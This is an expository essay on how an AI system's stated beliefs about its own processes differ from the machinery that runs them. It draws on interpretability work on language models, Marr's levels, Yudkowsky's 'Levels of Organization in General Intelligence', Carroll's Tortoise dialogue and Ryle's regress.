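# Beliefs as descriptions and the cognitive machinery that implements them in AI systems

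## Background: what a language model is made of and what a level is

An AI system can store or produce statements about how it sees, adds or decides. Such a statement is a declarative belief, meaning content that describes how things are and can be true or false (theories of belief differ on what else believing something requires). Cognitive machinery does the seeing, adding and deciding. It consists of the processes that carry out perception, recall, inference and action, whether or not anything describes them. A process implements a result when it produces that result, and a statement about the process can be accurate without implementing anything.

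A description of a process can be wrong without affecting the process. Suppose a washing machine's manual gives the final spin as eight minutes, but the controller runs it for five. The manual is wrong, but the laundry still comes out clean. Correcting the manual would not change the spin, and fitting a new controller that spins for six minutes would not change the manual, so there is no causal connection between them. Now suppose the controller reads its spin time from a card in a slot. Changing the figure on the card would change the spin. If the machine also printed a new card after every repair, changes to the spin would change the figure too, and the causal connection would run both ways.

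The same two questions apply to AI: does changing the description change the process, and does changing the process change the description? The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this distinction between description and process in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which divides a mind into five levels. Testing the distinction on an actual system requires some knowledge of the system's parts.

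### From text to the next word

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Most current ones are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in a row. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

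At each position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory for the whole network. The network's many layers run one after another, and each takes numbers from the residual stream, computes something from them and adds the result back. At the first layer, the vector for the word "is" encodes little more than which word it is. By the last layer, it encodes enough to predict the next token. The program multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and in this case "Austin" gets the highest score.

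Each layer has two components, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about Dallas in the vector at "is" must have arrived through attention. The MLP works within one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons.

After the program picks a token, it appends the token to the text and runs again. A model can therefore write intermediate steps as text and use them as input before it answers. This written reasoning, also called chain of thought, differs from the computation inside a single run, which is not written out.

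A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes one input, and the residual stream is made of them. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The vector is part of the weights, while the activation depends on the text. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they traced a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

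### Where the procedures come from

Training created that neuron without a programmer specifying it. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic rule adjusts the weights so that the model would have given the correct tokens slightly higher scores. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as example conversations, to change how the model behaves. People choose the text, the objective and the adjustment rule, but they do not write the procedures that the adjusted weights carry out.

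Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* says that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with older symbolic AI, whose programmers wrote its rules explicitly. A language model acquires its algorithms in training, and they are not located in any obvious place in the network.

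A programmer can usually explain how an ordinary program works, having decided how it would work. Nobody decided how a trained model would work, so any account of its procedure, including the model's own, is a hypothesis that somebody has to check against what happens inside the model.

### Reading activations and changing them

To check such a hypothesis, researchers need units to examine. Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, so much of the field turned from neurons to features, which are patterns of activity that often match a single concept. Researchers usually extract features by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. Lindsey and colleagues worked with 30 million of them. The choice of unit was in dispute in late 2026. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model serve one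 main function, treating positive and negative activations separately. In November, Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Whatever the unit, the easiest way to look for a piece of information is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations. To test whether the vector at "is" carries the name of a state, a researcher would run the model on many prompts about many cities, record the vectors, and train a probe to name the state from the vector alone. If the probe succeeds on cities it was not trained on, the vector carries that information.

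A successful probe shows only that information can be decoded from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traced the difficulty to a disconnect between the probe and the model. The probe is a separate classifier, and the score measures that classifier's performance.

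*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains an example small enough to work by hand. A network takes in three whole numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units:

- unit 1 = *i* + *j*
- unit 2 = *i* + *j* + *k*
- unit 3 = *k*
- output = (0 × unit 1) + (1 × unit 2) + (0 × unit 3)

With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on unit 1 recovers *i* + *j* without error on every input, but the network does not use that sum to produce its output. The weight leading out of unit 1 is zero, so forcing that unit to 50 leaves the output at 9, while forcing unit 2 to 10 changes the output to 10. A researcher who saw only the probe result might well conclude, wrongly, that the network adds in two stages, first *i* and *j* and then *k*.

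Forcing a unit to a chosen value is an intervention, a deliberate change to activations made to see what depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the Dallas prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku might have reached "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. They identified a group of features for Texas and, on a parallel prompt about Oakland, a group for California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer followed the altered intermediate step even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". In a further test, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, as one would expect if the model processes the two parts of the question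 separately before combining them.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the limits of this result. The model also uses a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can answer a question through an intermediate step that doesn't appear in its text, but it doesn't measure how often models do so.

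Researchers can also intervene by removing information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a method that Elazar and colleagues used in 2021. They trained a probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated the procedure to remove the property. Then they measured how the model's behaviour changed, using deletion of the same number of random directions as a control. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports that Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can reach high accuracy even on properties a model does not need for its task.

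Interventions can mislead too. An intervention may leave some of the targeted information in place, so the model may still be using it even if behaviour stays the same. It may also disturb other information, which could then be responsible for a change in behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposed measures for these two faults, called completeness and selectivity respectively. Still, a careful intervention gives evidence about whether the model uses the information, of a kind that a probe alone cannot.

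### Two meanings of "level"

Writers often use the word "level" in claims about how a mind works, and they mean two different things by it. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains them with the task of sorting a list of names. The computational level is what the system does, which is to put the names in order. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses to sort them. The implementation level is the physical form of that procedure, such as Python code running on a laptop or a person rearranging index cards.

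Bubble sort and merge sort are two procedures that can put the list Cruz, Adams, Baker in alphabetical order. Bubble sort compares neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order. It swaps Cruz with Adams, then Cruz with Baker, and finds nothing left to swap on the next pass. Merge sort splits the list into smaller lists, sorts those, and combines them by repeatedly taking whichever front name comes first alphabetically. Both produce Adams, Baker, Cruz. Every physical detail of a machine, taken together, determines which algorithm it runs, and the algorithm determines what the machine computes. The reverse does not hold, so nobody can tell from a correctly sorted list which procedure produced it. A comment in a program's code might describe it as merge sort even though it runs bubble sort. The program would still sort every list correctly, so a reader who relied on the comment would be right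 about what it computes but wrong about the algorithm.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. The computational level is the training objective, predicting the next token. The algorithmic level is the representations and procedures that training produces, and the implementation level is the weights and units that realise them. Knowing the objective alone helps predict a model's behaviour. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The objective suggests why GPT-4 did worse on the rarer number, but not what steps it used to count.

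A level of organisation is a layer of parts, each composed of parts from the layer below. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that Marr did not mean levels of this kind. In the sorting program, the sort consists of comparisons and swaps, a comparison consists of machine instructions, the instructions run on logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. The sort may itself be part of a program that prints an address book. A comparison is part of the sort, but bubble sort is a way of putting names in order rather than a part of it.

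McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argued that the number of levels of organisation in a system is an empirical question, to be settled separately for each system, and that Marr's scheme offers three perspectives on each of those levels. For example, the comparison inside the sort computes which of two names comes first. Its procedure might be to go letter by letter from the left until the names differ. Its physical form is a particular run of operations in a particular processor. Reading Marr's three levels as three layers of parts would imply that a mind has no more than three layers of nesting, which McClamrock thought false.

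The layers of a transformer are levels in neither sense, because they run in sequence and the twentieth is not composed of the nineteenth. Better candidates for levels of organisation inside a model would be neurons, then groups of neurons or features, then steps such as the one from Dallas to Texas, then the whole chain that ends in "Austin". Nobody designed these levels, so researchers have to discover them, and not all researchers start from the lowest one. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term programme of decomposing models into components, towards near-term safety work and research that characterises a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Yudkowsky's five levels are levels of organisation, because each supplies the material for the next.

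## The claim that beliefs describe thinking without carrying it out

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), published in print as a chapter in 2007, sets out a theory of how a general intelligence could work. In a short section on beliefs, Yudkowsky claims that a belief can describe any process, including every event inside a mind, but that a mind doesn't necessarily carry out the process by holding the belief.

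The paper reports no working system. Its case rests on human psychology, a few thought experiments and a diagnosis of why earlier AI failed.

### Five levels, and the awkward place of beliefs

Code is the lowest of Yudkowsky's five levels and corresponds to neurons in a brain. Sensory modalities such as sight and hearing come next and extract features like edges and textures from raw input. Concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from experience, stores and reuses. Someone with the concept "red" can recognise a red car and picture red grass. A thought is a structure of concepts, typically a sentence in the head, that a mind puts together once to build or change a mental image. Sequences of thoughts make up deliberation, which includes explaining, predicting and planning.

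To show how much happens below the level of thoughts, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb immediately, without reasoning about it. His own image was a pyramid-shaped bulb with smoothed edges. He noticed a brief conflict between the flat triangle and the solid bulb, but not how his mind detected the conflict or why it used the triangle's shape and ignored its colour. He offered this as an illustration rather than evidence, because introspection is unreliable.

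Yudkowsky compared modalities, concepts and thoughts on several characteristics. Beliefs match none of the three completely:

| | Modalities | Concepts | Thoughts | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | wired | learned | invented | learned |
| Degrees of freedom | representing | combinatorial | specific | specific |
| Immediacy | not applicable | stored | instantiated | stored |
| Regularity | invariant | recurrent | nonrecurrent | recurrent |

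A person can learn the belief that 31 December 1999 was a Friday, keep it and use it many times, as with a concept. But like a thought, the belief has the structure of a sentence and concerns one definite state of affairs. It is also true or false, whereas a concept is only useful or not useful. Yudkowsky classed beliefs with the learned material of the concept level but discussed them under thoughts because of their sentence-like structure. Both levels are above the modalities, so a belief about eyesight is on a different level from eyesight itself.

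### Edge detection

Yudkowsky's main example is how the visual system finds edges. *Pre-cueing, the Epistemic Role of Early Vision* describes the first stages of sight as extracting edges from variations in light intensity, then blobs from edges, then surfaces from blobs. In a much simplified version of the first step, five neighbouring points have brightness 20, 20, 20, 90 and 90. Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, 0, 70 and 0, and the large difference marks an edge between the third and fourth points.

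A person who had no beliefs about edge detection, or who believed that the eyes send out rays that feel for outlines, would see the edge of a table equally well. As with the washing machine and its manual, edge detection and beliefs about it have no causal effect on each other.

Edge detection is an easy case, though, because evolution built it long before anyone had theories about it, and people have no access to its steps. Doing long multiplication from a memorised rule is a harder case, because misremembering the rule does produce wrong answers. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, since he wrote that *not all* mental events happen because someone has a belief describing their rules.

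### The processes that use beliefs

A stored belief has no effect until something finds it and applies it. Yudkowsky used the word "sequitur" for any process that suggests a thought. One sequitur notices that part of a mental image fits a stored concept, which produces a thought of the form "X is a Y". Several others operate on beliefs. Consider the belief that switching on a kettle makes the water boil:

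- A person sees someone press the switch and expects boiling water. The sequitur has found a belief whose condition matches the scene, and has drawn the conclusion.
- A person wants boiling water and decides to press the switch. Here the search starts from the goal, finds a belief whose conclusion matches it, and turns the condition into a subgoal.
- A person wonders why the water boiled and thinks of the switch, working back from a question to a possible cause.
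- The kettle has been on for ten minutes, the water is cold, and the person is surprised. Another sequitur has detected a violated belief.

The belief is the same in all four cases and does not determine which one happens. If we added beliefs about how to use it, something would still have to apply those beliefs.

Sequiturs are therefore machinery in Yudkowsky's scheme. He put them on the same level as the modalities, and counted anything the mind knows about particular Xs and Ys as learned. He also thought that a sequitur that blindly drew every available conclusion would produce many useless ones, so other processes have to check its suggestions. They could check how often the belief has proved useful, for example, or whether its conclusion bears on a question the mind is already trying to answer.

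### What a belief does do: red billiards

Yudkowsky thought that beliefs have effects. He imagined an AI with a sensory modality for billiard balls that has concluded from experience that all red balls are gigantic. "Red" covers a region of colour space and "gigantic" a range of sizes. If the AI really has this belief, several things should follow.

An AI that believes red balls are gigantic has to imagine a gigantic ball whenever it imagines a red one. If it perceives that a ball is red before it perceives the ball's size, it expects the ball to be gigantic. If the ball turns out to be small, the conflict propagates back to the belief that produced the expectation. Any doubt about the belief also extends to the conclusions the AI draws from it.

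The belief controls the image when the AI is imagining, but it controls only the AI's expectations when the AI is looking, so the small red ball still registers as small. Replacing "gigantic" with "tiny" in the belief would change what the AI imagines and what surprises it, but not the process that measures a ball's size. Yudkowsky therefore advised looking for the effects of a belief in reasoning, decisions and actions.

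The example also sets a fairly demanding standard for having a belief. On this account, a program does not believe that "all red billiards are gigantic" if it stores that sentence but goes on imagining small red ones.

### The target: statements treated as a whole mind

Yudkowsky thought that traditional AI had confused beliefs with the machinery that uses them. Two of its standard tools, semantic networks and expert systems, stored knowledge as statements. A semantic network joins named nodes with labelled links, such as an "is a kind of" link from "hamburger" to "food". An expert system applies if-then rules gathered from specialists. He complained that such projects copied the sentences people can observe in their own thinking and left out the levels underneath, which people cannot observe.

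He illustrated the mistake with addition. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by combining their binary digits under a few local rules, such as that 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. Researchers who did not know this might try to build "Artificial Addition" by entering facts, such as that two plus two is four and twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven. They would need about 18 billion billion entries, one for every pair of 32-bit numbers. Although every entry would be true, the researchers would still not know how to add.

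Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was partly unfair. It shows what would happen to a field that made this mistake, but not that AI's troubles came from making it. He also thought the arithmetic database would be in better condition than a semantic network, because a stranger could work out from its entries that they were about addition. If someone replaced every name in a semantic network with a random code, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair".

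### The case for declarative AI

The founders of the declarative approach had good reasons for wanting to express knowledge as statements. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed the advice taker, a program whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it". He was trying to make descriptions affect behaviour. Programming a machine with commands requires knowing a good deal about the program and its current state. Stating a fact requires less of this knowledge, and the fact can be combined with others the machine already has to produce conclusions that nobody entered.

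McCarthy worked through the problem of getting from a desk at home to the airport. In the premises, the person is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. The home is walkable, the county is drivable, and a general rule allows walking between two places in a walkable area. From these the program deduces that the person can walk to the car, that the car can then reach the airport, and that the two steps together achieve the goal. Its last deduction is an instruction to walk to the car, which it carries out. Without the premise that the car is at home, the program can no longer derive the walk, so in this system changing the description changes the behavior.

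But McCarthy did not expect the sentences to do this alone. The advice taker had a routine that drew immediate conclusions from whatever premises it received, and McCarthy placed the program's intelligence, if any, in the procedures that chose those premises. In the airport case, these procedures would first search for facts filed under wanting to be at the airport, then under wanting to be anywhere, then under wanting anything. That is very close to what Yudkowsky later called a sequitur. In a 1987 draft, *Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that a program should represent all its information declaratively, and some of it procedurally as well, since otherwise "there wouldn't be a program to do anything".

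Patrick Hayes's "In Defence of Logic" (1977) treated logic as a way to state precisely what a representation means, without specifying how a program should process it. Kowalski (1979) credited Hayes with the idea that computation is controlled deduction, and analysed an algorithm as logic plus control. The logic states the facts of the problem and the control determines how the program uses them, so different procedures can use the same facts. Moore (1982), in *The role of logic in knowledge representation and commonsense reasoning*, argued that only systems based on logic had so far dealt with certain problems of incomplete knowledge. For example, someone may know that the keys are in the coat or the drawer, but not which. A sentence can express this with "or", but an ordinary picture has to show the keys in one particular place.

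Pentland and Fischler, in *A More Rational View of Logic*, objected that the "propositional doctrine" was far too extreme. Nils Nilsson, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, used that name for the view that AI is the study of how to represent knowledge in a logic-like form and manipulate it by rules of inference. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, gave the logicists credit for stressing the content of mental states but criticised their hope of describing knowledge independently of any use. McCarthy had considered that independence an advantage, because a program can later use a fact for a purpose that nobody foresaw when the program acquired it.

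Yudkowsky's claim is an argument against the idea that a large enough store of statements would amount to a mind. It is weaker against McCarthy and Hayes, who both distinguished the statements from the process that uses them. The main disagreement is about how much to put into statements. McCarthy wanted to write even the search heuristics as sentences wherever possible, and gave the advice taker an explicit premise that if *x* is at *y* and *y* is at *z*, then *x* is at *z*. Yudkowsky discussed a similar rule, that whoever travels from A to B and from B to C has travelled from A to C. He argued that a mind with visual imagery does not need to store this rule, because it can picture the route and see that the rule holds.

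### Whether belief alters what people see

Human vision offers some evidence on how far beliefs reach into lower-level machinery. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that open outwards at its ends looks longer than an equally long line with fins that fold back over it. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, recount how the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the illusion in 1983. People who have seen someone measure the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer. Fodor concluded that vision is encapsulated, meaning that it cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the same argument, and elsewhere limited the claim to "early vision", the first part of visual processing.

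The illusion shows that one belief fails to affect one percept. The long dispute about "cognitive penetration" is over whether beliefs ever affect perception. *Cognitive penetrability and emotion recognition in human facial expressions* gives a common definition, in which a perceptual experience depends causally on a cognitive state, such as a belief or a desire, through an internal, mental link. Closing one's eyes because one wants darkness does not count, since the desire changes the experience through a bodily movement.

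By 2016 psychologists had published more than 175 papers reporting that cognition affects perception. Some reported that a heavy backpack made hills look steeper, or that desirable objects looked closer. Some philosophers concluded that the boundary between perception and belief was vanishing. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argued that none of the studies gave compelling evidence and that a few recurring pitfalls explained the results. They extended the claim from early vision to everything people consciously see.

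In one case they discussed, an effect that looks like knowledge shaping vision is better explained by a sensitivity to certain contours that people acquire through looking. When an image is ambiguous between object and background, people tend to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as the object. This tendency disappears when the experimenter turns the outline upside down, even for people who still know what the shape is.

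The journal published 34 commentaries with the article. In one of them, *Perception, As You Make It*, Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017) objected that Firestone and Scholl had treated visual perception as if it were free of context. The role of attention is also disputed, since people's beliefs affect where they direct their attention, and attention affects what they see. *Cognitive Penetration and Attention* recounts that Firestone and Scholl compared many such effects to switching off the lights, which darkens the room whatever the reason. In their view, the belief prompts the change, but its content does not shape the result. They allowed that some richer cases of attention might not fit the comparison. In 2024, *The Critical Trigger for Cognitive Penetration* still described the conditions for penetration as a matter of debate.

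Experience may also shape vision without involving any belief. In the 1960s, Segall and colleagues reported that the Müller-Lyer illusion was weak or absent in some societies, and suggested that people acquire it by growing up among right-angled buildings. Amir and Firestone reject that explanation, partly because the illusion also occurs in other animals, in touch, and in people born blind who gained sight after treatment. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* points out that even if Segall and colleagues were right, culture would affect the visual system only indirectly, by changing what there is to look at. Being told about right-angled buildings would not have the same effect as seeing them.

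Yudkowsky's claim does not depend on who wins this dispute. The psychologists are arguing about beliefs concerning the thing seen, such as the length of a line, whereas the edge-detection example concerns beliefs about the visual system. Even if believing a fruit to be a banana made it look slightly yellower, a false theory of colour vision might still leave the colours unchanged. The visual system would still produce the yellowing, with the belief as one of its inputs. Yudkowsky accepts in his paper that learned categories and expectations affect how a mind groups the parts of an image, so his claim does not require complete encapsulation.

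### Exceptions for artificial minds

The separation between beliefs and machinery is partly a fact about human brains, and in Part III of the paper Yudkowsky listed ways an AI might differ. People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons. They cannot observe how they form memories, allocate attention or produce the next thought, so they cannot deliberately adjust these processes. An AI could have access to all of these processes, and it could also have a sensory modality for program code and the ability to rewrite its own code.

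An AI might also deliberate where humans rely on fixed processes. People form the concept "butterfly" automatically from seeing butterflies, while an AI might think carefully about what its concept should include. Conversely, it could use a fixed process where humans deliberate, by writing a small program and making it part of its thinking, as if a chess champion could add a search routine to their intuition about the board.

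Yudkowsky used an imaginary AI called Aisa to describe how an AI's beliefs about itself could come to affect its thinking. Aisa observes that it tends to use a certain heuristic in certain situations, and it learns to predict when it will do so and with what result. At this stage, its beliefs only describe the process. Then Aisa notices that giving more computing power to one of its subprocesses produces a useful kind of thought, and it begins to do that whenever such thoughts would help. Its beliefs now also change the process by influencing its decisions about where to direct computing power, but they still do not carry out the subprocess. Even with these exceptions, Yudkowsky held that beliefs and the cognitive machinery remain distinct and occupy different levels.

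He later thought the paper was more human-centred than he had intended. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalled that in 2002 he had thought he opposed humanlike designs for AI while "still looking to the human brain for inspiration". The scheme also assumes that programmers write the modalities and that the AI learns its beliefs afterwards. Language models do not fit that assumption, because the same training produces both their skills and their knowledge of facts. Only experiments can show how separate the two are inside the network.

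## Why a stated rule needs a mechanism to apply it

The idea that a stored belief does nothing until some process applies it is older than AI. Its best-known source is a comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford as well as writing the Alice books. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise has Achilles write down a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
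- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant another premise, (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles now needs (D), that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and after that he needs (E). Some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

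### The Tortoise as a program

A very small program can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it keeps a list of sentences, and can only add a sentence that someone types or check whether a given sentence is on the list. Someone types "P" and "if P then Q", and then asks for Q. The program finds no match. The person then types the rule of inference, "if P is true, and if P then Q, then Q is true". The program adds the rule to the list, but still finds no match for Q.

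Now a programmer adds a loop that searches the list for sentences of the form "if X then Y", checks whether X is also on the list, and adds Y if it is.

| Sentences on the list | Loop running? | Does Q appear? |
|---|---|---|
| P; if P then Q | no | no |
| P; if P then Q; the rule of inference | no | no |
| P; if P then Q | yes | yes |
| P | yes | no |

When the loop is running, the program does not need the written rule of inference, but it still needs the sentence "if P then Q". If someone changes that sentence to "if P then R", the program will add R instead of Q. The sentences therefore affect the result, but only through the loop.

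The programmer can write some rules either as sentences or as code. A line of code that adds Q whenever P appears could replace the sentence "if P then Q". A more general loop could instead read some of its own search rules from the list, as McCarthy wanted. However many rules the list contains, some process must still read it and act on it.

### Minds in general

In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied Carroll's point to all minds. He used the word "dynamic" for something that happens inside a cognitive system, as opposed to data the system stores and manipulates. The Tortoise needs the dynamic of adding Y to its beliefs when it already believes X and "if X then Y". A rock lacks this dynamic and no argument will give it one, so he concluded that a mind must be "created already in motion".

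Acting on a belief also takes a dynamic. Yudkowsky made up the word "fuzzle" for a label that a mind might attach to actions. Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling them off is fuzzle, and also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It can infer that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it will do nothing unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it labels fuzzle to the system that controls its movements. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to send fuzzle things to that system would not help, because acting on that belief requires the same missing dynamic. Yudkowsky described one exception, in which the mind already has a process that replaces its source code with code it believes to be more fuzzle. A good argument could then lead it to install the missing dynamic.

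A reader named Ari objected in the comments that a dynamic would need a second dynamic telling the mind to run the first, and so on forever. Another commenter replied that a dynamic does something rather than telling anyone to do it. The reply seems right about causes, since the physical state of the processor makes the loop in the small program run without any sentence instructing it to.

Yudkowsky's causal answer to Carroll's dialogue is enough to explain why a system behaves as it does, but it doesn't settle whether the inference is justified. A later commenter pointed out that having to start somewhere does not show that one has started in the right place. Anyone who reads the dialogue as a puzzle about justification will find Yudkowsky's answer incomplete.

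Human minds have this mechanism, but it doesn't always operate. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of knowing that "aqua" is Latin for water, seeing the word "aqueduct", and failing to connect the two. The commenter suspected that the two facts often don't come to mind at the same time, so the inference never happens.

### Ryle's regress

Half a century after Carroll, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the same puzzle against the theory that an act is intelligent because the agent first considers some proposition about how to do it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim. The pupil can recite them all from memory but may still play badly. The right maxim may not come to mind when the pupil needs it. If it does, the pupil may not see that it fits the position, or may not know how to apply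 it.

Ryle's main argument is a regress. People can consider a proposition more or less intelligently. If every intelligent act had to follow an earlier intelligent act of considering a proposition, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world where no one can borrow money because no one has any.

He added a second regress about the step from thought to action. If considering a maxim and moving the bishop are separate acts, something has to connect them. On the theory he was attacking, this go-between must both understand the maxim and move the body, but thinking cannot move the body. The go-between therefore splits into a part that understands and a part that acts, and these need another go-between to connect them.

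Ryle also distinguished two ways of having information, museum-possession and workshop-possession. Someone may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a memorised list. But if they learn how far Nettlebed is from Henley and can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, Ryle would say that they no longer really know the distance from Oxford to Henley. Yudkowsky set a similar standard with the red billiard balls, where storing the sentence is not enough for having the belief.

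Ryle still saw a use for rules. Logicians extract them from the practice of people who already reason well, and teachers give them to beginners. He allowed that a person who does not know how to act may fall back on maxims, as learners do. A stated rule can therefore help someone learn a skill even if it plays no part in skilled performance.

### The reply, and what survives it

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a kind of knowing that something is true. Most philosophers agreed for a long time. Then in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view, known as intellectualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the regress they were answering from three premises:

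1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. Using one's knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating the proposition.

Contemplating is also an action, so the first premise implies that it requires knowing how to contemplate. The second premise implies that knowing how to contemplate means knowing a further proposition, and the third implies that the person must contemplate that proposition too. Ryle's supporters reject the second premise.

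Stanley and Williamson argued that the fault lies in the first premise, which is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Contemplation need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate it, so the regress stops there. Carl Ginet had already rejected the third premise in 1975. He noted that people leaving a room show they know how the door opens by turning the knob and pushing, usually without formulating any sentence about doors.

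Other philosophers have tried to repair the regress argument. In *Against Intellectualism* (2005), Noë thought that a version close to Ryle's could succeed, though he did not defend Ryle's own. One proposal replaces contemplating knowledge with employing it, and holds that a person has to know how to employ a piece of knowledge in order to employ it. Intellectualists answer that employing knowledge may be more like a reflex than an action. Stanley added that if this requirement is fair, it applies equally to knowing how, so Ryle faces a regress too. Brian Weatherson's version (2017) drops the requirement that the act be intentional. Applying the right maxim can be intelligent even when nobody decides to apply it, so it still seems to require knowing how.

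Intellectualists also have to account for the chess pupil. In their basic account, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. But if an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim," the beginner can correctly believe this and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson replied that the swimmer has to know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", which many critics found obscure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese tried to clarify the idea in 2015 by comparing it to computer programs. She proposed that a system represents a task practically when it breaks the task down into the smallest operations it can already execute, together with ways of combining them. Someone who represents swimming in this way is therefore able to swim.

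Philosophers still disagree about whether know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. But each intellectualist reply relies on knowledge taking effect without the person consulting a further proposition, whether by reflex, automatically, or through operations the system can already execute. Pavese's programs, for instance, need a machine with the right basic operations. Both camps therefore accept that something other than a consulted proposition applies what a person knows, but they disagree about whether it counts as part of the knowing.

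### Behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour guided by one

If a mechanism can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, an observer may find it hard to tell which rule it follows. The philosopher Quine (1970) illustrated this in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* with two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a modern one, which classify exactly the same sentences as grammatical. In his example, boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

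For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes the behavior correctly, and guides behavior if it helps cause it. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. The law of falling bodies fits falling stones without guiding them. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, who are guided by neither, apart from scraps remembered from school.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers believed that native speakers are guided by rules they cannot state. Quine didn't rule this out, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence. If two grammars allow the same sentences, no list of acceptable sentences will show which one a speaker unconsciously uses. For example, one grammar might build "Ann saw Bob" from "Ann" and "saw Bob", and another from "Ann saw" and "Bob". Quine argued that asking speakers which is correct won't help, because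 linguists do not yet know what the question means. He thought better evidence might come from other things speakers are disposed to do, such as which rearrangements of a sentence they accept.

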